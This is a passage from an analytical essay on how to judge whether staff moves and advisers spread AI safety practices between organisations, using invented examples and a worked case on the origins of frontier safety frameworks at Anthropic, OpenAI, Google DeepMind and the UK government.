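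They applied it to an experiment on conflict among American middle-school students. Researchers randomly picked 28 of 56 schools to host a programme, then randomly picked students there to attend meetings about conflict. They later asked students whether they wore a wristband endorsing the programme's message. Compared with students in schools without the programme, those who attended and had a friend attending were about 30 percentage points more likely to say they wore one. Those who did not attend but had a friend who did were about 15 points more likely. Comparing these two groups would have given an effect of 15 points, half the real one, because the comparison group had been influenced too.

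The approach also has to allow for some people being more likely to be exposed than others. Aronow and Samii simulated an experiment on real friendship networks from 144 school classes, using the number of after-school activities as the outcome. In the simulation, having a treated friend raised that number by 25%, or roughly half an activity. A simple difference in averages overstated the effect by 0.42 of an activity, and its margin of error excluded the true effect in all 500 runs. Students with many friends were more likely to have a treated one, and apparently joined more activities anyway. Giving more weight to students whose exposure was less likely removed the bias. A well-connected company may similarly be more likely both to hire from Alder and to adopt safeguards for its own reasons.

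Aronow and Samii could work out those weights exactly because a lottery had decided who was treated. An evaluator of staff moves has no lottery and must guess how likely each organisation was to get a carrier. Aronow and Samii also say that analysts must use substantive judgement to decide how far influence reaches. If analysts map that influence wrongly, the method still produces estimates with no visible sign of error, but each one averages over situations that the mapping wrongly treats as the same, such as a company with one junior recruit from Alder and a company whose head of safety came from there.

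In principle, though, modelling the links between adopters works better than grouping them. When Claessens and colleagues let each nation's results depend on its distance from others, the worst rate of false findings from geography fell to 23%, and the method could still detect moderate real relationships. Modelling shared ancestry through language removed the false findings that came from ancestry. But they had 236 nations, and data on four or five AI organisations can support only an exposure model about as simple as the calculations with *h*, in which adoption depends on whether there was a carrier and the evaluator states the probabilities.

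The last option is to decline to estimate. This is the right choice when the verdict changes within the range of *h* that informed people consider plausible, or when every possible comparison organisation has strong ties to Alder. Its cost is that a funder still has to decide something, and may fall back on the uncorrected comparison. It is better to refuse a single figure but publish the limits. If the evaluator has no idea how many of Birch's 6 points came through Alder, the effect on Alder is between 4 and 10, which at least rules out the idea that the team did nothing. (The lower limit holds only if Alder's influence on Birch was helpful.)

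### When weakly connected organisations are different

An organisation with no ties to Alder is likely to differ from it in other ways. It may be smaller, work in another country, or build models too weak to help anyone make a pathogen. If it never adopts a two-week testing rule, it may not need one, so we can't infer from its inaction what Alder's closest rivals would have done alone. This objection is serious, and economists faced the same dilemma when they chose comparison areas for the Empowerment Zones.

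Comparing changes instead of levels removes any constant gap between Elm and Alder, but not a gap that would have widened anyway. For instance, rising public worry about the most capable models would put more pressure on Alder than on a company with weaker models.

The evaluator can check whether Elm is a fair comparison by looking at safeguards that no carrier could have affected. Suppose that before anyone left Alder, the two companies had each faced eight decisions about earlier safeguards, and that Alder adopted seven and Elm six, at about the same times. In that case they were responding to similar pressures, and Elm is probably a fair comparison. If Elm had adopted only one of the eight, it would be a poor comparison, however few ties it had. With only eight decisions, it is easier to show that a comparison is bad than that it is good.

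Using both a close comparison and a distant one also helps, because their errors are often in opposite directions. Birch picked up some of Alder's practice, so comparing with Birch makes Alder's effect look too small. Elm picked up none but is under less pressure to test than Alder, so comparing with Elm makes the effect look too large. If Elm's score rose by only 1, the two comparisons give 4 and 9, and the true figure of 8 lies between them. This method works only if we know the direction of each error. If Elm were under more pressure than Alder, perhaps because its own government was about to regulate it, both comparisons could be too low.

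Sometimes no distant organisation makes a useful comparison. A safeguard that matters only for the most capable models concerns a handful of companies that recruit from the same small pool of people. An evaluator can still use a close rival to set the lower limit. The upper limit has to come from evidence inside the companies, such as what a rival's staff had planned before the rival hired anyone from Alder.

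## Correcting conclusions drawn from dates

The same dates can support opposite conclusions, though they look firmer than comparisons because we can see which rule came out first without judging whether Elm resembles Alder. Suppose that Cedar published its two-week rule three weeks after Alder did. One reader might conclude that Cedar copied Alder, and so credit Alder with both rules. Another might think that no company can write and approve a safety rule in three weeks, conclude that the two acted at almost the same time and that the rule would have appeared anyway, and so doubt that Alder deserves much credit even for its own.

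The three weeks can't settle this. To show that Alder caused the rule, an evaluator has to estimate how soon Cedar would have acted without it. To show that the rule was due, an evaluator needs evidence that Cedar worked without Alder's help. (The frontier safety frameworks, which came out within months of one another, invite both readings.)

### Simultaneous discovery

The idea that near-simultaneous work would have happened anyway comes from the study of science. In 1922 the sociologist William Ogburn (not the Ogburn of the fast-food example) and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions made independently by several people at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place and do not depend on a single inventor. For example, Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace both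 arrived at evolution by natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray sought patents on the telephone at almost the same moment.

Robert Merton, another sociologist, took the idea further. In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", meaning discoveries that several scientists make without access to one another's work. He included discoveries that only one person seems to have made. For example, many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again.

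The argument works for Cavendish because the later scientists could not have copied him, but it fails for Cedar if someone who had worked on Alder's draft brought the rule there. Both companies would then have published a rule that only Alder's staff had thought of, which is Galton's problem of duplicate copies again.

Even independent discoveries are weaker evidence of inevitability than they seem. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, warned that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody has identified well. He argued that if funders cut the number of scientists working on a problem, its solution may stop being inevitable, at least for a while. Few people know how to test an AI model for dangerous abilities, so losing one team could delay a safeguard considerably.

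Independent discovery is also not especially common. Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists of twin discoveries show only that it can happen, because nobody compiled them from a full census of ideas. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. A study of structural biology, where researchers deposit their protein models confidentially before publishing, found that more than one team had worked independently on 2.9% of proteins.

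Clancy uses these figures to make a rough forecast that if someone else has a 2% to 3% chance of publishing a given idea each year, there is a 54% to 67% chance that nobody will do so within 20 years. This assumes a constant yearly chance, and Clancy adds that people rediscover ideas more often when everyone can see that they will be important. Testing for widely feared abilities is probably such an idea, and adopting a rule is easier than making a discovery. An unusual safeguard that only one team wanted could have taken much longer to appear elsewhere.

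After the First World War broke out, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85%. Before the war, the titles of American papers had resembled those from Germany and its allies about as closely as they resembled other American titles. Clancy reports that this resemblance declined steadily until the war ended. Some of the earlier similarity therefore probably depended on contact between scientists, and contact may also explain some of the similarity between rules that AI companies seem to have reached independently.

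Acting at the same time is better evidence of independent development when the organisations have no ties and share an obvious reason to act. INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist* gives the example of more than 150 teams looking for a Covid-19 vaccine, which can be explained without anyone carrying the idea between them. The article also notes that critics attacked Ogburn and Thomas's list of simultaneous inventions for being vague about what counts as the same invention. Safeguards have this problem too. If Alder and Cedar both test models before release but only Alder waits for the results, only the testing counts as a shared safeguard.

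### When the clock should start

Publication dates are easy to find, but someone who changes employers may have learned of a practice months before anyone published it. Suppose Alder's safety team drafted the two-week rule in July, and Cedar's recruit left that team in August and joined Cedar in September. When Alder published the rule in January, the recruit, who knew the draft, had been at Cedar for more than four months. Cedar's rule came three weeks after Alder's because the two companies finished at about the same time, so the short gap is not evidence that Cedar worked alone.

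The evaluator should count from the first date when the adopter had contact with someone who knew the practice. For Pettit and the institute, that could be a job interview, which could easily have been a month or two before her first day. For Birch, it could be February, when the consultant joined its advisory panel. An adviser can suggest a rule at once but may have no vote on it, so the evaluator should note both the date of contact and the date when the person gained any power to decide.

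Companies have also been keeping some work private for longer. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (cited in Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent, new data shows*). Staff who left during an embargo could know things that no outsider had read. Nolan also cites figures from the data company Zeki Data showing that, of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

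The apparent adopter may also have published late. If Cedar had used the rule internally for a year before publishing it, Alder may have learned it from Cedar. Patent records can mislead in a similar way, because the American patent office generally keeps applications confidential for at least 18 months. Structural biologists can check who was working on what from the deposits in their database, but AI companies have no shared register of unpublished safeguards, so an evaluator has to ask for dated drafts.

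### Delays between one job and the next

A person who resigns might not start their next job for months. A notice period keeps them employed for a fixed time after resigning, and during garden leave the employer keeps paying them but does not let them take another job. A non-compete clause bars them from joining or founding a competing business for some time after they leave.

Non-competes are unenforceable in California, where Google and many other technology companies have their headquarters, and in 2023 the state extended its ban to agreements made elsewhere. Britain allows them within limits. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) relayed reports that Google DeepMind was using them in Britain to keep some staff from joining rivals for months, and that some senior researchers faced a year of paid garden leave. Google replied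 that its contracts were in line with market standards and it used non-competes selectively.

Ward Hadaway's *Restrictive covenants and reform* explains that British courts enforce a non-compete only if it protects a legitimate business interest and is reasonable in scope, length and geographical area. The government is concerned that employees obey clauses a court would reject. An evaluator therefore can't work out a start date from the law alone and should look for the date the person actually began work.

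These rules may soon change. The UK government (2025) published a working paper on options for reform in November 2025 and took responses until 18 February 2026. On 9 October 2026 the Prime Minister promised legislation to stop non-competes from holding back hiring by start-ups. McCafferty (2026) noted in *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses* that the announcement included no detail on how the law would work. According to a Ukrainian news report (Syzov, 2026), the AI minister said that Britain would also look at long notice periods. The month before, a start-up founded by former Google DeepMind staff had published an open letter, signed by 20 founders, calling for an end to non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave.

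A ban on non-competes alone might not shorten the waits by much. In *Non-compete reform back on the table*, Mishcon de Reya expects the reforms to leave garden leave clauses untouched and reports that some employers have been giving more senior recruits longer notice periods.

The delay also depends on where the person goes. A non-compete may not delay a move from a company to a government institute, since the institute is not a competing business, but a notice period would. For a move out of government, the evaluator should look up the restrictions that applied to the person's exact post on the day they left.

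A waiting period between jobs can cancel the advantage of knowing about research before it is published. If a researcher finishes a paper that is under a six-month embargo, resigns, and then sits out a six-month non-compete, the paper comes out as the new job begins. A match between the paper and the new employer's practice is then weak evidence of who brought the idea there, since anyone there could have read the paper. Without the non-compete, the researcher could have arrived six months before the paper came out.

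The adopter also needs time to draft a safeguard and get it approved. If the institute's approval committee met only every two months, a protocol it passed three weeks after Pettit arrived was probably under way before she came.

### What a quick adoption is worth

Once the clock starts in the right place, the evaluator can ask how surprising a quick adoption would have been without the carrier. Suppose that an organisation like the institute has a 5% chance of adopting the two-week rule in any month without a carrier, and a 20% chance in any month with one. The chance that it adopts within *n* months is

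*1 − (1 − monthly chance)ⁿ*

If the monthly chance of adoption is 5% without the newcomer's influence and 20% with it, the chance of adoption within three months is about 14% (1 − 0.95³) without it and about 49% (1 − 0.8³) with it. Adoption within three months is therefore about 3.4 times as likely if the newcomer made a difference, and observing it would raise the estimated probability that they did from 30% to 59%.

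The evidence weakens as the gap grows. The table gives the chance of adoption in one particular month after the carrier's arrival.

| Month of adoption | With a carrier's influence | Without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20% | 5% | 4.0 |
| 3rd | 12.8% | 4.5% | 2.8 |
| 6th | 6.6% | 3.9% | 1.7 |
| 9th | 3.4% | 3.3% | 1.0 |
| 12th | 1.7% | 2.8% | 0.6 |

An adoption in the ninth month is no evidence either way, and one in the twelfth is weak evidence that the carrier was not responsible, because someone that persuasive would probably have succeeded sooner. The ratio therefore depends on when the count starts. If the institute adopted its protocol in Pettit's third month but had been consulting her for five months before her first, the adoption came in the eighth month of contact and the ratio drops from 2.8 to 1.2. That is probably too low, since she had less power before she joined.

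Drafting time also weakens the evidence. If a newcomer's idea needs at least two months to become a rule, the newcomer can raise the chance of adoption only from the third month. The chance of adoption within three months is then 28% instead of 49%, and the ratio falls from 3.4 to about 1.9.

An evaluator could estimate the 5% by adding up the months that similar organisations spent with neither a carrier nor the rule. If the total is 120 months, and six of these organisations adopted the rule in that time, the monthly chance is about 5%. That chance may vary over time, though. If a scare about AI and pathogens raised it to 15% during the three months in question and left the chance with a carrier at 20%, the ratio of the two would be only 1.3. The argument that Alder caused Cedar's adoption because Cedar followed closely usually goes wrong by ignoring such events.

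If the 20% figure is right, the carrier probably affected when the organisation adopted the rule more than whether it did. An organisation with a 5% monthly chance of adopting the rule takes 20 months on average, and one with a 20% chance takes five, so the carrier brings adoption forward by about 15 months.

### If the adopter had already decided

All of this assumes that an organisation without a carrier's influence has the ordinary 5% monthly chance of adopting the rule. But an organisation that hired Pettit because it had already decided on the rule might have a 30% chance of finishing its preparations in any month, whatever she does. It would then adopt the rule within three months 66% of the time, which is more often than an organisation that she had to persuade. Adoption within three months would therefore favour selection over carrying by about 1.3 to 1.

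An evaluator should therefore list selection as a separate explanation. In the table below, the starting estimates are 30% that Pettit brought the rule, 20% that the institute had already decided, and 50% that neither happened.

| Explanation | Starting estimate | Chance of adoption within three months | Estimate after a quick adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pettit carried the rule | 30% | 49% | 42% |
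| The institute had already decided | 20% | 66% | 38% |
| Neither | 50% | 14% | 20% |

Including selection lowers Pettit's share from 59% to 42%, and a quick adoption nearly doubles the estimate for selection. Dates can do little more to separate these two explanations, so the evaluator needs the kind of internal evidence used in process tracing.

### Waits that the adopter did not choose

Delays fixed by rule can still help separate them, because they change when a recruit arrives for reasons unrelated to what the adopter wants. Suppose two testers of similar rank leave Alder on the same day for two similar companies, and their contracts make one wait six months and the other twelve. Only one company has its recruit from the seventh month to the twelfth. With the monthly chances used above, that company has a 74% chance of adopting the rule in those six months, and the other has a 26% chance.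 If the recruits make no difference, the two chances should be about the same. A single pair could easily mislead, but 20 pairs would probably give a clear answer.

In practice, senior people tend to have longer waits, and they also know more and have more power, so the evaluator should compare people of similar rank. If Google uses non-competes selectively, it may well reserve them for staff whose knowledge matters most. TechRepublic also reports that some British researchers were considering moving to California to escape non-competes, and people who do that may be unusually keen to start. A recruit may also talk to the new employer during the wait.

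A company that had already decided to adopt a rule might also delay it until the expert it was hiring arrived. It would then adopt the rule after the expert's arrival, but that would be evidence that the expert affected when the rule appeared and perhaps its form, not whether it appeared.

A change in the law could provide a larger experiment. When the American patent office began to disclose applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it granted them, researchers compared applicants from just before and just after the change. Clancy reports that earlier disclosure cut later applications that overlapped with pending ones by 5% to 15%. If Britain restricts non-competes, an evaluator could similarly compare recruits who left just before the law changed with those who left just after. This would work only if the law didn't also change who chose to move.

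### Three checks on the dates

The quickest check is whether the adopter approved the safeguard before its first contact with the person it later hired. If the institute had approved a compulsory wait before it first spoke to Pettit, she can't have introduced it. The hiring date is less reliable because an adopter may consult someone long before hiring them.

Dated documents are better evidence of who came first than memories, because people like to have been first. Merton's rule of thumb is that when a biography says a scientist cared little about priority, it often describes a fight over priority a few pages later. One biography calls the surgeon W. S. Halsted indifferent to priority, then prints a letter in which he claimed to have anticipated another doctor's work by about six years. A director who remembers deciding on testing in December may be right, but an email from December would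 be much stronger evidence.

Evaluators more easily overlook arrivals that no adoption followed. Merton observed that historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others worked on the same problem without solving it. Likewise, evaluators hear about Pettit because a protocol followed her arrival. Suppose that ten organisations hired someone from Alder's safety team and only two adopted the rule within three months. If such recruits raised the monthly chance of adoption from 5% to 20%, about five of the ten should have adopted it in that time. Without any influence, one or two would be normal. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for all ten gives odds of about 5 to 1 in favour of no influence, although either of the two quick adoptions alone would have favoured influence by 3.4 to 1.

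This is evidence about Alder's recruits in general, and Pettit may have been an exception. But frequent hiring can make almost any adoption look as if a newcomer caused it. If a former Alder employee joins Birch every two months on average, on dates unrelated to Birch's policies, there is a 78% chance that at least one arrived in the three months before any given adoption. Large flows of staff, like the one from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, make such coincidences likely. Zeki's figures also exclude managers and executives, who are the most likely to have the power to adopt a safeguard.

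The evaluator should also list the practices that the newcomer knew but the new employer did not adopt. Suppose Pettit had worked on six of Alder's testing rules, all of them useful to a government institute, and the institute adopted only the one that its director had asked about at her interview. That pattern fits selection better than carrying, because a persuasive newcomer would probably have got at least one of the others adopted. If she had raised each rule's chance of adoption to 20% a month, any given rule would have had only a 7% chance of still being absent after a year. The five absences are not independent, since a new employee may put all her effort into one proposal and a tight budget can block several at once. The list should leave out rules that the institute had no use for, such as one about who at Alder signs off a release.

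## Worked case on frontier safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frontier safety frameworks within eight months of one another, each under a different name, and the British government recommended much the same practice under a fourth name. An observer could easily conclude that the four arrived at the idea separately. If they did, frameworks were probably coming whoever went first. The invented case also had four adopters, and before anyone looked for people who might have carried the idea between them, the evidence favoured general pressure by about 51 to 1.

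### The dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | OpenAI favours public standards on when a developer should stop a training run |
| 8 March 2023 | Anthropic promises commitments tied to capability thresholds |
| July 2023 | Leading AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House |
| 7 September 2023 | The UK Frontier AI Taskforce names Paul Christiano to its advisory board and announces a partnership with ARC Evals |
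| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| 26 September 2023 | ARC Evals, now METR, publishes its own post on responsible scaling policies |
| September 2023, day unknown | Britain's Technology Secretary asks AI companies to publish their safety policies |
| 26 October 2023 | OpenAI describes the framework it is writing |
| 27 October 2023 | Six companies publish replies, and the UK government publishes a guide |
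| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework, and 16 companies sign commitments in Seoul |
| December 2025 | METR counts 12 companies with frameworks |

In March, Anthropic said it planned to make "externally legible commitments" to develop models beyond a certain capability threshold only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an independent outside body evaluate its models. The month before, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had favoured public standards for stopping a training run or judging a model safe to release. Both companies had therefore published the outline of the idea half a year before either had a policy.

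The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the companies that answered the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan. The government released its guide, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the same day. The guide lists nine processes, beginning with "responsible capability scaling", in which a company sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to specific protections at each one, and prepares to pause if the protections are not ready. The guide offered options, and no company had to follow it.

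The Seoul commitments went further, because the companies that signed them promised to publish frameworks. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), four more companies have joined the original 16.

An evaluator comparing texts should use the versions in force at the time. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy, as METR's *Published company policies* shows, and a later one may contain details that a rival introduced first. Publication order can also mislead. ARC Evals published its post a week after Anthropic's policy came out, which could suggest that ARC Evals copied Anthropic, but Anthropic says the influence ran the other way.

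### Credits in the documents

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2023) described its commitments as "designed in the spirit of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) framework" that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". In the announcement, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the framework, "which inspired our approach". Six weeks later, according to *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, the company's chief executive told governments at the summit that the Alignment Research Center, ARC Evals' parent body, had "initially suggested" the idea.

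In the post now listed as METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, ARC Evals credited Christiano with "much of the intellectual content and design" and thanked Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language. In a personal post about the 2026 revision of Anthropic's policy, Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, recalls working with METR in 2023 to "develop and pitch" the basic idea. This suggests that companies heard the idea before the public did.

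These credits are good evidence. They date from the first weeks, before anyone had much reason to argue over who invented frameworks, and Anthropic gave up a claim to originality by printing them. (It may have gained something as well, since the support of a respected evaluator made the policy look more serious.)

The British government did not claim originality either. Its officials wrote that the guide "consolidates leading thinking" from companies, research institutes and civil society groups they had worked with. ARC Evals said it had been consulting "several parties" about responsible scaling, and in a footnote it cited a California state senator's press release, Anthropic's policy, and a speech by Donelan as examples of discussion. If the footnote was in the original post, a British minister was talking about responsible scaling before ARC Evals had published anything on it. But ARC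 Evals revised the post a month later and could have added the footnote then.

OpenAI gave a smaller credit in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which recognised other organisations for publishing responsible scaling policies and linked those words to ARC Evals' post, not Anthropic's policy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* describes the framework as similar in structure to ARC Evals' outline, though with new terms.

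### What reached each adopter, and how

The five questions about a single move work for advisers as well as new employees. Christiano and Anthropic are the clearest case to apply them to.

He knew the practice because he had designed much of it. He also had some influence over Anthropic's version. Anthropic wrote that it had consulted him and ARC Evals in developing its tests for autonomous abilities. Because he advised on the policy directly, he adds 0.5 to ARC's exposure score for Anthropic, regardless of when he was a trustee.

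The third question, whether Anthropic lacked the practice beforehand, is much harder to answer. Its March promise already tied a safety requirement to a capability threshold, which is the essential structure. Karnofsky says only that the pitch happened in 2023. If ARC Evals pitched the idea in January, the March promise could be the first result. If the pitch came in April, Anthropic had the basic idea first, and ARC Evals helped turn it into a policy. A dated email from that winter would be better evidence than comparisons of the texts.

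Some details of the policy are Anthropic's own. Amodei told the summit that he had devised and proposed its AI safety levels, which he modelled loosely on the American levels for handling dangerous germs. He spent 10 to 20% of his time on the policy for three months and wrote several drafts from scratch, while a co-founder spent half their time on it. Others came from ARC Evals' speciality. One of the two conditions for reaching the third safety level was a 50% success rate on a list of tasks testing whether a model could replicate itself without human help.

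Some of the ties here don't appear in a list of jobs and board seats. Karnofsky had no post at Anthropic in 2023, but he is married to Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, and Open Philanthropy had recommended about $1.5 million in grants to ARC in 2022. Neither fact shows that he carried ideas between the two organizations, but an evaluator should not assume that ARC and Anthropic were unconnected before they worked on a policy draft.

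His later move, to Anthropic, is a clearer case. He began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it, joined full-time in January 2025, and led the February 2026 revision, so he gets full marks for both knowledge and power. Yet the revision loosened commitments of the kind he had helped METR propose, a change he attributes to what he saw inside Anthropic.

The British government's guide appeared seven weeks after Christiano's role as an adviser and the government's partnership with ARC Evals became public. The government may have appointed him because it already liked the idea of thresholds, but it could hardly have reached that view without hearing from the small circle promoting it. Officials also added ideas of their own, such as asking companies to tell governments when a model reached a threshold and to set lower "buffer" thresholds so that a model could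 not jump past the important ones.

In *Reflections on AISI*, Geoffrey Irving reports that in his first few days at the British institute, after leaving DeepMind, colleagues asked for his input on the wording of the Seoul commitments so that the technical details would be right. A text already existed, so he can't have introduced the idea, though he may have changed its form.

ARC Evals had expected staff moves like these. It wrote in September 2023 that companies' practices, and the people who had put them into effect, would become valuable to anyone making broader rules, who would then have "people to hire". The designers of frameworks thus counted on staff moves as one way for the practice to reach governments. When an evaluator finds former company staff drafting official rules on thresholds, that is partly what the designers hoped for.

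No one is known to have carried knowledge of a safety framework between OpenAI and a government. Christiano left OpenAI in January 2021, before any such framework existed. But OpenAI's documents contain two details that a company working alone would probably not have chosen.

ARC Evals used "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA) for a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles, and noted that others called this self-replication. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*, which introduced its new team, listed the risk under the same full phrase and abbreviation. The shared wording fits their history, since ARC had tested an early GPT-4 for this ability at OpenAI's invitation.

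The other detail is a dollar figure. In September 2023, Anthropic defined catastrophic risk as thousands of deaths or "hundreds of billions of dollars" in damage. In December, OpenAI defined it as hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severe harm to many people. ARC Evals' post contains no such figure, which suggests Anthropic as the source. But the number is round, and if one company in five would have chosen it independently, the match makes borrowing at most five times more likely. Anthropic's founders had also worked at OpenAI until about the start of 2021, so both companies could have got the habit of thinking on that scale from that shared period.

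Google DeepMind's role is the hardest to judge. Ten of its staff co-wrote the May 2023 paper on testing for extreme risks with Christiano, and it later worked with METR on a trial risk assessment. Those ties show that its staff knew the idea early, but not where its framework came from. The company may well have been among the idea's sources, since its researchers were the largest group on that paper.

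### Signs of separate roots

OpenAI's own account is the best evidence that frontier safety frameworks did not have a single origin. In a statement for the British summit, OpenAI (2023) described a Deployment Safety Board, run jointly with Microsoft, that had to approve the release of any model above a certain capability threshold. The board's first case was GPT-4, and OpenAI planned to use the lessons in its new framework. So OpenAI had a rule tying capability to extra scrutiny before Anthropic or ARC Evals published anything about responsible scaling. By OpenAI's description, however, the board reviewed only releases, not decisions to train a model, so it was not a precedent for the public commitments to stop training that are part of a framework.

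OpenAI also said it avoided the name "responsible scaling policy" because models can become much more capable without growing in scale, for example through better algorithms. The disagreement is real, but objecting to the name also shows that OpenAI had studied the idea. The British government's phrase, "responsible capability scaling", appeared the next day and may have addressed the same objection.

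The frameworks differ more in design than in name. Anthropic gave each model a single safety level, and reaching a new level triggered a package of protections. OpenAI scored four kinds of risk separately, including persuasion, which Anthropic's first policy did not cover. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) describes this as a matrix, with each risk rated low, medium, high or critical before and after the company applies its safeguards. OpenAI would release a model only if every rating after safeguards was medium or below, and would keep developing it only if every one was high or below. Google DeepMind organised its framework around "critical capability levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a particular route.

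Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of every peer would have scored 54%. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk. If companies had been copying one another's frameworks closely, more of the good practices would probably have spread. But the study is weak evidence about borrowing, because the scores measure quality and two frameworks can get the same score for different reasons.

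General pressure may also have been enough to produce something like a framework. In July 2023 the companies had already promised the White House to test their models and protect them from theft, and Anthropic acknowledged that the measures for its models at the time largely overlapped with those promises. The summit then gave all the companies a deadline for having something to show. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public ratings, especially when reputation affects hiring or dealings with regulators.

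Informed observers at the time, though, were asking for frameworks from companies other than Anthropic without being confident of getting them. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a dialogue published in the autumn of 2023, the participants had only one real policy to discuss, Anthropic's, which one of them thought had no real force. They worried that OpenAI or Google DeepMind would be more likely to adopt weak policies, and they left open whether Google DeepMind would do anything official. Their doubts make it harder to believe that the frameworks were bound to appear on their own.

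### Anthropic's claims about its rivals

Anthropic hoped from the start that other companies would follow its example. In its September 2023 announcement, it said it hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to solve safety problems. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to the British request, it said it wanted all frontier developers to adopt such policies. In early 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that within a few months "the other companies all followed suit", and that Anthropic often causes others to follow it.

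The claim appears again in the February 2026 announcement of version 3.0, where Anthropic (2026) reviews its original hopes one by one. The company concedes that its thresholds were more ambiguous than expected and did little to build agreement about risk, and that government action has been slow. It counts the spread of similar frameworks among its successes and says its policy "did encourage" other companies.

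The dates support this less well than they seem to. OpenAI's framework came three months after Anthropic's, but Google DeepMind's took eight, and METR had only three such policies to study when it first compared them in August 2024, which fits badly with "all". OpenAI's three-month gap is also uninformative, because it should be measured from OpenAI's first contact with the idea. Before Anthropic's announcement, ARC had tested GPT-4, and an OpenAI employee had helped organise the February 2023 workshop on dangerous abilities. By 26 October, five weeks after the announcement, OpenAI had a team, a leader and a list of risks. It could have put those together in five weeks, but it could equally have started in the summer.

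On 26 September, ARC Evals said it was realistic to hope that "more than one AI developer" would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months. That could have been a guess based on Anthropic's example, or ARC Evals may already have been talking to another company. If that company was OpenAI, those talks would have influenced its December framework a good deal, and Anthropic's announcement perhaps only a little.

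Other evidence favours Anthropic. The damage figure in OpenAI's framework matches the one in Anthropic's text, not ARC Evals'. Anthropic also showed that a company could publish such a policy and keep selling its products, which an outline from a non-profit could not show. And OpenAI encouraged others in the industry to adopt "similar approaches", which suggests it saw itself as joining an existing effort.

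Anthropic's statement is probably true in the weak sense that its policy made OpenAI's more likely or earlier to some degree. The stronger reading, that rivals have frameworks because Anthropic had one, leaves out the roles of ARC Evals and the British request. The credit Anthropic gave others in 2023 is better evidence on this than its 2026 review, because the company had nothing to gain then by sharing credit and now has a record to defend.

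Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy may allow a cleaner test of whether the company influences its rivals' safeguards. It introduced regular Risk Reports, which assess the danger from all of Anthropic's models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals. Neither was among the five components that ARC Evals listed in 2023. GovAI hopes other companies will adopt both. If a rival publishes the same unusual combination, and no law or outside group has asked for it, Anthropic will have a much better claim to have prompted it.

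### How many separate adoptions are left

The table scores the four organisations on what each seems to have got from someone else.

| Adopter | Whether it would have had a framework | The form it took | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Unknown, because of the March promise | Partly from Christiano and ARC Evals, with its own safety levels | Carried |
| UK government | Unknown | From advisers, companies and researchers, with its own additions | Carried |
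| OpenAI | Partly independent, because of the board with Microsoft | Partly from ARC Evals' post and Anthropic's policy | Common source |
| Google DeepMind | Unknown | Own design, origin unclear | Unknown |

"Carried" here covers advice as well as jobs, and for the British government it is a judgment about the most likely route. The officials who wrote the guide could have drawn on Christiano's advisory role, the partnership or ordinary reading, and the record does not show which mattered most.

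The same assumptions as for the two-week rule can be applied to whether frameworks would have spread without ARC Evals. An independent adoption is then about 2.7 times as likely if general pressure was enough, and a carried one is no evidence either way. Anthropic and the British government drop out because their adoptions count as carried. Suppose there is a 75% chance that OpenAI depended decisively on ARC Evals or Anthropic, and a 50% chance that Google DeepMind did. This reduces their ratios to about 1.17 and 1.42, so the four adoptions together favour the view that general pressure was enough by about 1.65 to 1.

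An evaluator who started with even odds would end up at 62%, rather than the 98% reached with the uncorrected count. The expected number of independent adoptions is 0.75 out of four.

Both percentages are guesses, and the one for Google DeepMind essentially means "unknown". If its staff produced minutes showing that they had planned the framework alone, the combined ratio would rise to about 3 to 1. If OpenAI also did this, the ratio would be about 7 to 1. Even that is far below 51, because two of the four adopters said publicly where they got the idea.

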